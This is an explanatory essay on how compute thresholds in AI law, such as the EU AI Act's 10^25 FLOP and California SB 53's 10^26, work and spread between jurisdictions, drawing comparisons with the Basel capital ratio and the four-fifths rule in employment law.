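# How one jurisdiction's numeric threshold becomes a global default for AI rules

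## What a number does in an AI rule

A numeric threshold is a fixed quantity that separates cases that a rule treats differently. Speed limits and tax bands are everyday examples. In laws on artificial intelligence, the best-known thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to build a model. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), and SB 53, a California statute of 2025, sets one ten times higher, at 10^26. Governments and companies often borrow such numbers from one another, sometimes for purposes the first drafters did not have in mind, so it matters what a number was for in the original rule.

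Meta released the language model Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training it took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU's threshold but less than two-fifths of California's. Under the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 51*), regulators presume that a model trained with this much computation is among the most capable and carries "systemic risk", which means roughly harm to health, safety or rights on a scale that can spread across the market. Under California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, as *California SB 53*, 2025), the same model is not a "frontier model", and its size brings no duties.

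### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers that a computer stores in a kind of scientific notation. The legal definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page covers any mathematical operation or assignment involving such numbers. California also counts integer operations, which would make a difference only if developers moved their training to integer arithmetic. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) mentions that possibility but notes that floating point dominates at present.

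FLOP, a count of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs at that rate for a week. Training Llama 3.1 405B in a week would have taken about 200,000 such chips, and more in practice, since chips do not run at their rated speed the whole time.

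Nobody has to count the operations one by one. The common estimate is

C = 6ND

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the words and word fragments that it processes). The derivation of the 6 is in Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce a prediction, so this forward pass costs about 2N operations. It then works back through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, and this backward pass costs about twice as much, 4N. Together that makes 6N per token, and D tokens make 6ND. With Llama's 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

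6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

which is the figure Meta gives. The formula also gives the point at which the run passed the EU's line. Each trillion tokens cost about 2.4 × 10^24 operations, so the total reached 10^25 after roughly 4.1 trillion tokens, a little over a quarter of the way through. To reach California's line with the same model, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

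A small model can also cross a compute threshold if it is trained on enough text. One with 8 billion parameters would need more than 200 trillion tokens to reach 10^25. *UberWeb* (2026) lists Qwen3-8B, a model of that size trained on 36 trillion tokens, at 1.7 × 10^24.

The estimate depends on which parameters are counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers, while the later Chinchilla study counted all parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only part of the network, and *UberWeb* follows the practice of setting N to the number of parameters active for each token. If a tenth of the parameters are active, the estimate is a tenth of what it would be if all of them were counted.

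Lawmakers must also decide which computing counts toward the total. Meta's 3.8 × 10^25 covers pre-training, the long first stage on general text. California also counts any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The AI Act's recitals (the explanatory passages before its articles) also include generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler preferred to count pre-training alone. They estimated that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pre-training compute, and they thought it impractical to measure again each time another company adapted a model. Their figures are from 2024, and their argument weakens if developers use a larger share of their computing in the later stages.

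### Why write a number at all

Instead of setting a number, a legislature could require developers of dangerous models to take reasonable care. Lawyers call a requirement like this a standard (unrelated to technical standards) and a more precise one a rule. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) treats the choice between them as a question of when a law gets its content and who pays for working it out. Lawmakers work out a rule's content in advance, but much of a standard's content is left until someone has acted and a judge or regulator has to decide whether the conduct was good enough.

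Rules tend to take more work to write than standards, but standards tend to take more work to use, both for the people who must guess what the law requires of them and for the officials who apply it later. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act as the lawmakers wanted if they can easily find out what a rule means for something they are about to do.

The AI Act puts a standard and a numeric rule in the same article. Under the standard, a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. To apply the standard alone, a developer would have to find out what the best models can do, choose tests and defend the comparison, and it could not finish until its own model existed. The threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations spares the developer most of this work, because it can estimate training compute from the planned model size and amount of data before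 training starts. California's legislature wrote the same preference for easily applied tests into SB 53. When the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must consider how early a developer can know whether the law applies, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

The drawback of a number is that it will catch some models that pose little danger and miss some that pose a lot. Kaplow discusses this problem as over- and underinclusiveness.

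It is not obvious that a rule suits frontier AI. Kaplow argues that a rule is worth the effort of writing when many people use it, and *From Principles to Rules* (2024) points out that only a handful of developers can be at the frontier at any given time, so a regulator could perhaps assess each one individually. But someone still has to decide which developers those are, and a numeric threshold makes that easy, including for the large majority outside the group. A later legislature that borrows the number also avoids much of the drafting effort that counts against rules, but it has no assurance that the number fits a different purpose.

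### Four jobs for the same digits

California uses 10^26 operations as a trigger, a threshold that decides whether duties apply at all. A foundation model (a general model adaptable to many tasks) trained with more than that many operations is a frontier model, whether or not it is dangerous. Its developer must publish a transparency report when it releases the model, and must report any critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it.

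The EU's 10^25 threshold creates a rebuttable presumption, a legal conclusion that follows from a fact unless the party shows otherwise. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The provider may submit arguments with the notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the classification stands, and the provider must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The threshold mainly shifts the burden of proof, but it also triggers the duty to notify, which applies even if the provider's arguments later succeed.

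A pass mark is a threshold that a system must meet to be accepted. For example, a developer might release a model only if it refuses at least 95% of the harmful requests in a test. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) offers a more ambitious template, in which a system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. The paper does not specify either amount. Aviation has set equivalent values. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

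Finally, a number can set a safe harbour, a level below which a party is exempt. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, had one for companies that adapt other people's models. Fine-tuning a covered model with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have produced only a "derivative" of it, while heavier fine-tuning would have created a new covered model. SB 53 has a partial safe harbour based on revenue. A frontier developer whose group had annual revenue of $500 million or less must still file the basic reports, but it does not have to write and publish a safety framework.

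Whether a threshold is a safe harbour for developers who stay under it depends on the rest of the law. Under California's SB 53, it is close to one. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists changes to the bill that exclude foundation models below the compute threshold and remove the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the bill covers. In the EU, the threshold is not a safe harbour, because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 on other criteria, including capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the top models.

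The table shows how a threshold of 10^25 would apply, in each of the four roles, to a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and to a smaller model just below the threshold.

| Job given to 10^25 | Model at 3.8 × 10^25 | Model at 9 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Developer owes the duties, however harmless the model | This line creates no duties |
| Rebuttable presumption | Developer must show that the model is not dangerous | Regulator must show that the model is dangerous |
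| Pass mark (as an upper limit) | Developer may not release the model | Developer may release the model |
| Safe harbour | Regulator judges the model on its merits | Regulator leaves the model alone, however dangerous |

A legislature could copy a number exactly and still give it any of the roles in these rows. If 10^25 were a pass mark, it would have kept Llama 3.1 405B off the market because of how much computation its training used, without anyone having tested what the model could do. Older numbers could be repurposed in the same way, including the one in the four-fifths rule. Under this US guideline, agencies treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact, but not as a final finding.

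### Compute, capability and risk

Koessler and colleagues distinguish thresholds by what they measure: training compute, capability or risk. More compute tends to make a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm, but both relationships are only approximate.

The link from compute to capability rests on scaling laws, which relate the size of a training run to the model's loss, its error in predicting text. Kaplan and colleagues, using far smaller models than today's, fitted a relation in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05. If that relation held at current sizes, a model trained with ten times the compute, the gap between the EU's threshold and California's, would have about 11% less loss. It is hard to say how much more a model could do as a result. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that early models in the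 development of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic and then improved sharply at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from the way the tests are scored. Either way, a regulator could not have predicted from compute alone when the model would learn to add.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires further safeguards. It might be the ability to give someone working instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Testers can apply the threshold only once they have a model and a reliable way to test it. Even an accurate result is not enough to predict how much harm to expect, because that also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are, and how well prepared society is.

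A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. Koessler and colleagues point out that such a limit can use the same unit, such as expected deaths, for both cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a company does not accidentally treat one more strictly than the other. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to see its risk estimate and then decide that it is acceptable. But nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, and a company that has to stay under a limit has a reason to estimate low. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to build or release.

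They accept compute only as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination, and Heim and Koessler agree. In terms of the four jobs, compute can serve as a trigger or a presumption but should not be a pass mark. This seems right, mostly because a trigger that catches a harmless model wastes some staff time, whereas a pass mark that catches it keeps a useful product from everyone. The case is weaker for dangerous models, since one that slips under a trigger may get no official examination at all.

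SB 53 uses both compute and capability thresholds. A compute threshold of 10^26 operations determines which models count as frontier models. Large frontier developers must then describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Another legislature can copy the compute threshold from the statute but not the capability thresholds, because SB 53 leaves those to each company.

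## What research says about why rules spread

Regulatory diffusion occurs when one government's adoption of a rule makes adoption elsewhere more likely. The diffusion is de jure if other governments write the rule into their own law, and de facto if companies follow it where no law requires them to. Two governments can also settle on the same round figure without diffusion, for example because they face the same problem at the same time and consult similar experts.

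Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, treat independent choice as the null hypothesis, which a researcher must rule out before claiming diffusion. They were studying the spread of free markets and democracy in the late twentieth century, when many governments faced the same falling transport costs and might have opened their economies for that reason alone. An exact number makes independent choice somewhat easier to rule out. If two statutes both set a threshold at 3.7 × 10^25 operations, nobody would attribute the match to chance. A shared threshold of 10^26 is weaker evidence because drafters like round powers of ten, so a researcher would also want matching definitions or a drafter who admits to borrowing.

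### Four mechanisms

Simmons and colleagues sort the explanations for diffusion into coercion, competition, learning and emulation.

Under coercion, a powerful country or institution makes a weaker government worse off if it refuses a policy. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, can make reforms a condition of its loans. To show that coercion explains an adoption, a researcher has to identify who applied the pressure, show that they favoured the policy, and trace the channel, for instance by showing that the adopters depended heavily on IMF money. In a softer form of coercion, a dominant country picks one of several workable rules and others adopt it because they would lose more by differing than by following. A threshold that spreads by coercion should appear mainly in places that depend on its source, and it should be at risk of being dropped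 once the pressure stops, since the adopters didn't choose it for its merits.

Rules spread through competition among equals when one government changes its policy because a rival for investment or export sales has changed its own. Evidence for this has to link a country to its actual competitors, not just measure how much it trades. One study that Simmons and colleagues introduce did this for bilateral investment treaties, which protect foreign investors, and found that developing countries were much more likely to sign one when their closest competitors had. But competition need not produce identical numbers. A legislature that fears losing AI developers to a neighbour has a reason to set its compute threshold higher than the neighbour's, so that fewer companies have duties under the law. It would copy the exact figure only if companies valued uniformity for its own sake.

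A government learns when results elsewhere change its beliefs about what works, so adoptions should follow successes. This learning can be badly skewed. Another study in the same collection, on cuts in public-sector employment in rich countries in the 1980s and 1990s, found that governments acted on evidence that cuts had helped an economy but heavily discounted evidence that a larger public sector was good for growth. Learning about a numeric threshold takes time, because somebody has to apply the number and see what happens. It should also change the number fairly often, because the first drafters are unlikely to have chosen exactly the right figure, and experience with a threshold of 10^25 might suggest that it is too low or too high.

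Emulation, or imitation, means copying someone because of who they are. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) compares learning to a child who avoids a hot burner after seeing someone touch it, and imitation to a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did. Governments that imitate others sometimes adopt rules they cannot put into practice. Simmons and colleagues cite research showing that many developing countries ratified international treaties guaranteeing welfare rights, but welfare spending rose afterwards only in developed countries. A threshold that spreads by emulation should come from a prominent source and spread quickly, with the exact number unchanged and little discussion of results. A legislature might adopt it even if no company in its territory comes near it.

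### Telling them apart: smoking laws in 675 cities

A single adoption often fits several of these explanations. If a town bans smoking in restaurants after the city next door does, the council may have studied the city's results, worried less about losing diners, or wanted to look as modern as the city. Shipan and Volden tried to separate these explanations using antismoking laws in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. The laws restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to cigarettes. For each year, they estimated the odds that a city without a given law would pass one, controlling for income, education, smoking rates and other local conditions that might lead similar cities to pass the same laws independently.

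They gave each mechanism its own measure. The table shows the results when they tested the mechanisms one at a time.

| Mechanism | What changes | Odds that the city adopts the law |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Local laws cover 10 percentage points more of the state's population | 49% higher |
| Competition | More people live nearby without the law, relative to the city's own population (by one standard deviation) | 33% lower |
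| Imitation | The nearest bigger city has the law | About three times as high |
| Coercion | The state has its own law | 26% lower |
| Coercion | The state also bars cities from legislating | 94% lower |

Much of the apparent effect of imitation came from other mechanisms. When Shipan and Volden put all the measures into one model, the coefficient for the nearest bigger city fell by more than half, mainly because cities were also learning from their neighbours. The remaining effect corresponds to about 58% higher odds of adoption. When they replaced each measure with its value from two years earlier, the imitation effect fell again, by nearly half, while the effects of learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. This is what one would expect if a council that wants to look like its bigger neighbour does so at once or loses interest. Larger cities learned more from others and imitated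 less.

The study's obvious weakness is that it measures councils' opportunity to learn, based on how many people already lived under such a law, rather than whether they learned anything. Shipan and Volden defend this measure by arguing that cities rarely repealed these laws and health researchers found them effective, so a council that looked at the evidence would probably have been encouraged. The measure would be harder to defend for an AI threshold whose benefits nobody has established. Ten legislatures could adopt the same threshold whether or not any of them had studied its results.

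The figures for coercion also show that a higher level of government can stop diffusion as well as cause it. But the threat of a ban on local laws can temporarily speed up their spread. In the three months before North Carolina's ban took effect, localities passed 89 new smoking regulations, compared with 16 in all the time before that.

### The California effect

David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, argued in the 1990s that trade can lead governments to tighten their rules as well as loosen them, and called the tightening the California effect. People who worry about competition between governments usually expect the opposite, a race to the bottom in which each one loosens its rules to attract business. Vogel gave car emissions as the prime example of the California effect in an interview for *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S* (Ma and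 Woods, 2022). Los Angeles had very bad air in the 1970s, and California obtained an exemption that let it set stricter limits than the federal government's.

The effect has two steps. First, a carmaker that wants to sell in California has to meet the state's limits, and it may find one design for every market cheaper than two. Second, it then has a reason to ask other governments for the same limits, because competitors there have not yet paid for the technology. Something like this happened in Europe in the 1980s, when German carmakers were already building cars to American standards for export. This strengthened their government's support for stricter limits across the European Community.

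Case studies like this don't show how common the effect is. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, tested for it in up to 147 countries, excluding the EU and other rich countries. They graded each country's limits for new petrol cars from 0 to 4, based on the EU's numbered series of emission standards. For each country, they then calculated the average strictness of limits in the countries that bought its cars and car parts, giving more weight to bigger buyers. A country one standard deviation higher on this measure in 2003–2007 had 90.2% higher odds of having limits a grade stricter in 2008. The corresponding figure for foreign investment in its car industry was 44.7%.

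Comparisons between countries can mislead, since countries that export many cars differ from the rest in other ways. Perkins and Neumayer therefore also followed changes within each country from 1993 to 2008. The export result held, but the investment result disappeared, which means little because the investment data had so many gaps. The study does not show that carmakers lobbied governments. Governments may have followed the example of their largest export markets, which would be closer to emulation. Most of the developing countries that adopted strict limits chose the EU's version over the American one, so the first large market to regulate did not necessarily become the model.

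*Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) provides evidence against a general California effect. It examined the pollution control costs of US states' environmental policies between 1977 and 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California". This is largely compatible with Vogel's argument, which is strongest for rules on the product itself. Pollution control spending includes cleaning up factories, and a factory in Ohio does not have to meet California's smokestack rules to sell its goods in California.

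A compute threshold falls between a rule on how products are made and a rule on the products themselves. Like a rule on factories, it is based on how a developer made a model, but the EU applies it to models that companies place on its market, wherever they trained them.

### Bradford's five conditions

Columbia law professor Anu Bradford named the global spread of EU rules in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). A shorter version, *Exporting Standards* (2014), sets out five conditions under which one jurisdiction can regulate global business without treaties or threats.

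The first condition is a large market, because companies will comply only if they gain more from selling there than compliance costs them. American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in the EU, largely ignored its directive on recycling old vehicles, while Japanese and Korean companies adapted to it. The jurisdiction also needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them, if necessary by shutting them out of the market.

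The jurisdiction's rules must be strict. A company that meets the strictest rule will usually meet the laxer ones too, so a lenient regulator's rules don't spread. The rules must also apply to inelastic targets, which cannot move away. European consumers stay in Europe whatever the food safety rules are, but a tax on financial trades could send the trading elsewhere.

Even then, a company might comply in Europe and carry on as before everywhere else. The last condition, non-divisibility, is that separating the markets is impossible or not worth the cost. The reason can be legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal could not go ahead even though the American authorities had cleared it, because two companies cannot merge in only one country. The reason can also be technical. Bradford's example is Google, which had trouble separating European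 data from the rest and changed its practices globally. Or it can be purely economic, as when Dow decided to make all its chemicals to EU standards. Other markets can be separated. Film companies sold DVDs with different region codes, and an employer can easily pay different minimum wages in different countries.

Bradford counts car emissions as a divisible case, because manufacturers use different technologies for different markets. Yet Perkins and Neumayer found that emissions standards spread among governments. Divisibility seems to hinder de facto diffusion more than de jure diffusion. A company that can make separate versions may still prefer to make one, and lobby for laws that make that profitable.

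For AI, the conditions apply more naturally to the duties behind a threshold than to the threshold itself, because a number like 10^25 does not by itself change how a company builds its models. If crossing the threshold means testing a model before release, the company may well run one set of tests for all markets. If it means sending a form to Brussels, the company has nothing to extend to other markets. It is also unclear which law is strictest. The EU's threshold covers more models than California's, but a law with a low threshold and light duties could easily be less demanding than one with a high threshold and heavy duties.

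### What the critics say

Some critics call the Brussels effect regulatory imperialism. Bradford replies that the EU writes these rules mainly to hold its own single market together, and that its influence abroad is largely a by-product. That is a fair answer about motives, but foreign companies still have to pay to comply with rules that voters in their own countries never chose. Cato Institute's *The Brussels Effect*, a market-liberal review of Bradford's later book, criticizes EU policymakers for often failing to estimate a rule's costs beforehand. Bradford claims only that the rules spread, not that they are efficient. If both are right, market forces would spread a badly chosen threshold about as readily as a good one.

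Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, expect the AI Act to have influence abroad, but argue that its product safety approach gives only limited protection to fundamental rights and that countries copying the Act would copy this weakness. The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power to do so, and protecting fundamental rights is not a sufficient legal basis on its own. The drafters therefore relied mainly on the EU's power over the single market and modelled the Act on product safety law. A company that provides a high-risk system must make sure it meets technical requirements before selling it, and usually does the checking itself. Almada and Radu are especially concerned that the EU was pushing a planned human rights convention on AI at the Council of Europe, a separate organisation, towards the same approach.

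Almada and Radu themselves acknowledge that the EU has decades of experience with product safety law, and that its system of coordination might avoid the enforcement problems of European data protection. A country with no AI law could also be better off with an imperfect one. But that does not answer the concern that, in the case of the convention, the spread of one model could crowd out a better one.

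In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) doubts that the EU will set the global rules for AI. Earlier writers disagreed about this. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung were confident that the EU's AI Act would have effects abroad, while Alex Engler expected many companies to separate their European operations from the rest. Crum's alternative is experimentalist governance, a theory that Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin developed for cases where several governments face a similar problem and none knows the best solution. Each government tries its own approach, watches what happens elsewhere and borrows selectively. The EU would therefore borrow ideas as well as supply them.

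Crum gives three reasons why AI differs from the digital services where the Brussels effect worked well. AI's risks are much less certain, companies may want regulation because it makes customers trust their products, and a few giants may not dominate the market. The AI Act also leaves a lot open, which makes it a poor template. Crum cites the declaration from the February 2025 Paris AI summit as an early sign. It echoed many of the Act's concerns but didn't name the Act as a major inspiration, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it.

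These arguments work better for the Act as a whole than for its compute threshold. Only a handful of developers train frontier models, whatever happens in the market for AI applications. Many of the law's provisions are open-ended, and the 10^25 threshold is one of the few that another legislature could easily copy. Crum places the two theories at different points on a spectrum rather than treating them as opposites. The difference between them should show up in how thresholds change over time. If governments are experimenting, they should revise their thresholds as they compare results, and the EU should sometimes follow someone else.

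### How 8% became the world's bank capital ratio

Banking offers an older example of a single number that spread around the world. A bank's capital is, roughly, the part of its funding that can absorb losses before depositors lose anything. National rules on how much capital a bank needed used to vary widely. *Capital adequacy and the Basel Accord of 1988* (Goodhart, 2011) describes a 1974 survey for the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from the main industrial countries. The continental European countries tended to require risk-weighted capital ratios, while the English-speaking countries had no formal ratio.

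By the 1980s the capital ratios of the big international banks were falling. A country that acted alone to reverse this risked putting its own banks at a disadvantage. In early 1987 the American and British authorities proposed a joint method. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) describes the method, which multiplies the value of each asset by one of five risk weights from 0% to 100%. The agreement covered how to measure capital adequacy but did not set one public minimum for every bank. The Bank of England would continue to set a confidential ratio for each bank, and both countries would run their old and new requirements side by side for a time.

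The Basel Committee then reached a wider agreement on risk weights. It published a consultation paper in December 1987 and released the Basel Capital Accord to banks in July 1988. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) hosts the committee, and the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee* gives the aims as strengthening the international banking system and removing a source of unequal competition. The Accord's minimum was:

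capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

The countries negotiated the 8% figure, since the weighting method determined only the denominator of the ratio and not how much capital to require. A generous definition of capital made the figure easier to accept. Core capital, mainly shareholders' equity, had to reach only 4% of weighted assets. The other half could consist of softer items, such as undisclosed reserves and certain reserves for bad loans. Two banks could therefore both report 8% but have quite different abilities to absorb losses.

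All the countries in the original group had adopted the Accord by 1993. Quillin, in a study of the negotiations, notes that over 100 countries had implemented it by the late 1990s, although it had no enforcement mechanism and no systematic campaign to promote it. Regulators wanted to be seen enforcing it, and banks wanted to comply. Those motives suggest emulation. Simmons and colleagues instead use the Accord as an example of soft coercion, in which powerful countries settle on a rule and the rest are expected to join in. Bradford cites research in which countries with lax capital rules adopted stricter ones to attract foreign money, which is competition. The number of adopters doesn't show which of these mattered most.

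The case fits Bradford's conditions poorly, because capital is her main example of something that can move away from strict rules. But the major financial centres tightened their rules together, which left banks fewer attractive places to go. Meeting the standard also had some commercial value, because a bank could use it to reassure its lenders.

Uniform rules gave supervisors and investors a common measure for banks in different countries and limited how far the participating governments could undercut one another. They also gave every bank the same reasons to shift toward assets with lower weights. In the final Accord, an ordinary company loan had a weight of 100% and a home mortgage 50%. Suppose a bank had $100 million of company loans and the minimum $8 million of capital. If it replaced half the loans with mortgages, its weighted assets would fall to $75 million, and it could make another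 $25 million of company loans without raising any capital. Its capital would still be 8% of its weighted assets, but would have dropped from 8% to 6.4% of its total assets.

Banks could also take more risk inside a category. Loans to secure and struggling companies carried the same weight, but struggling companies paid more interest. *The Basel Proposals*, from the trade publication GlobalCapital, describes this as a perverse incentive to make riskier loans. Cato Institute's *International Banking Regulation* argues that the risk categories made the financial system less stable and failed to level the playing field. Cato is generally sceptical of regulation, but according to Ward, a Cambridge researcher, most people in the field had come to think the Accord outdated and too reliant on fixed rules. The committee itself proposed a wholesale reform in June 1999, eleven years after the original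 Accord.

Even after that, the risk-weighted ratio could mislead. In 2006 UBS and Credit Suisse advertised their strong capital positions. This was accurate on the risk-weighted measure, but their capital was at its lowest level ever relative to total assets.

Later Basel rules have not spread so easily, even though the same committee wrote them. In 2013, American regulators adopted the first part of Basel III, the version that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Ten years later they proposed to implement the rest and raise capital requirements for the largest banks by nearly 20%. According to Money and Banking's *Basel Endgame*, the United States was still debating in July 2025 whether to follow the international standard.

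### Which AI numbers should spread

If this research carries over to AI, several things should be true of the numbers in AI rules:

- Compute thresholds should appear in more laws than pass marks do, because a legislature can copy a compute threshold without also agreeing on a test and on someone to run it.
- Where legislatures are emulating a prominent law, they should copy its exact digits within a year or two, even in places with no frontier developer. Where they are learning from results, the copies should come later and the digits should often differ.
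- Governments that compete for AI developers should set their compute thresholds at or above their rivals' levels, or set none.
- Companies should extend a foreign rule to all their markets when it governs how they build or test a model, and keep to the local minimum when it governs filings or features they can easily change by country.
- Copied numbers should often end up with different definitions and duties from the original, since the digits are the easiest part of a rule to copy.

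## How the four-fifths ratio spread through software and audits

The four-fifths rule, which sets a cutoff at 80% of the highest group's selection rate, began in California as an aid to state investigators. US agencies have used it to look for adverse impact, also called disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice harms one group more than others. Programmers have since built the 80% cutoff into software for checking AI models, including models used in fields where the rule never applied.

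### A compromise between 70% and 90%

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in employment. Many employers used written tests, and it was unclear whether a test could break the law if it screened out far more Black applicants than white ones, even if the employer didn't intend it. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court decided that it could. Duke Power had required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test, and neither had much to do with doing the job well. After *Griggs*, an employer whose test had this kind of disparate impact had to show that the test was related to the work.

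Investigators still had to decide how big a difference was worth pursuing. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, traced the 80% figure to guidelines that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission issued in 1972. They found no official explanation for it, but quoted an account from a 2006 handbook by Dan Biddle. According to Biddle, some drafters wanted to start with a proper statistical test, but the commission's consultants, who would have to enforce the guidelines, could not realistically run one. Some drafters favoured a 70% threshold and others 90%, so they compromised on 80%. A statistical test would be considered only if the ratio fell below that.

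Nothing in this account suggests that anyone derived the 80% figure from evidence about discrimination. Its main merits were that both camps could accept it and investigators could do the calculation by hand.

The federal government began using the four-fifths figure within two years. The Office of Federal Contract Compliance, which policed companies with government contracts, used it in a 1974 memo as a trigger for closer scrutiny. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other agencies adopted it in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The EEOC needed a way to sort cases. According to an interview that year with its chair, Eleanor Holmes Norton, it had up to 80,000 investigations a year.

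### The federal rule and its exceptions

Under the Guidelines, an investigator calculates the selection rate for each race, sex or ethnic group, finds the highest rate, and divides each of the others by it:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

In the agencies' example, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The impact ratios for the last three groups are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. Only the ratio for American Indian applicants is below four-fifths and indicates adverse impact. The ratio for Hispanic applicants passes because exactly 0.80 is enough.

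The agencies qualified the ratio in both directions. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged members of a group from applying. A larger difference may not count if the figures are "based on small numbers and are not statistically significant", or if special recruiting has made the applicant pool unusual. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, investigators may look at results over a longer period, or at someone else's results from the same procedure in similar circumstances. In questions and answers published in 1979, the agencies added that the ratio was "not intended as a legal definition" and that determining adverse impact was "not purely arithmetic".

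They also limited where it applied. The Guidelines cover hiring, promotion and other employment decisions, and they exclude discrimination by age or disability.

In practice, the ratio mattered more to employers than these caveats might suggest. Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the agencies did not require an employer to validate a test that had no adverse impact. Validation, which means showing that a test measures something the job requires, was technical and expensive, so employers had a strong incentive to keep their ratios above four-fifths.

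Courts have mostly treated the ratio as only a rule of thumb. A disparate-impact case has three stages. First, the worker must show that a particular practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that does less harm to the group. The ratio bears only on the first stage, and even there courts generally prefer tests of statistical significance. A ratio below 0.8 is sometimes enough to get past that stage, but often isn't when the samples are small. A ratio above 0.8 doesn't necessarily clear the employer either. Watkins and Chen report that in *EEOC v. Schuster Co.* (2021), a federal court found that satisfying the four-fifths rule was not an adequate defence when other statistical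 tests showed a disparity.

### What the ratio misses

The ratio is calculated from two percentages, so it doesn't reflect how many people they represent. A small gap between low selection rates can also produce a lower ratio than a large gap between high ones. The table applies the ratio to six cases, three of them from Raghavan and Kim.

| Less-selected group | More-selected group | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | What else matters |
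|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 90% | 0.74 | Fails | The gap is 23 percentage points |
| 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.71 | Fails | The gap could easily be chance |
| 8,200 of 10,000 | 9,900 of 10,000 | 0.83 | Passes | Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap |
| 95% | 99% | 0.96 | Passes | The first group's rejection rate is five times as high |
| 1.5% | 2% | 0.75 | Fails | The gap is half a percentage point |
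| 73% | 90% | 0.81 | Passes | The gap is 17 percentage points |

The evidence in the second case is weak. If the employer had picked 12 of the 20 names at random, the four-fifths rule would still have flagged the result about 65% of the time, because only an even split of six people from each group would pass. One more hire from the less-selected group would have raised the ratio from 0.71 to 0.86.

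The third case is the reverse. With 10,000 people in each group, chance would typically shift the gap between the two selection rates by around 0.4 percentage points. The actual gap is 17 points, so 1,700 more people in one group miss out, but the ratio is still above 0.8.

The result also depends on whether one counts the people selected or rejected. At selection rates of 95% and 99%, the rejection rates are 5% and 1%. An employer might reasonably care more about the selection rates, but the rejection rates matter more for a fraud check on benefit claims, where nearly everyone gets through. Watkins and Chen point out that swapping the outcomes creates a different measure, and the legal scholar Elaine Shoben wrote about this problem in the late 1970s.

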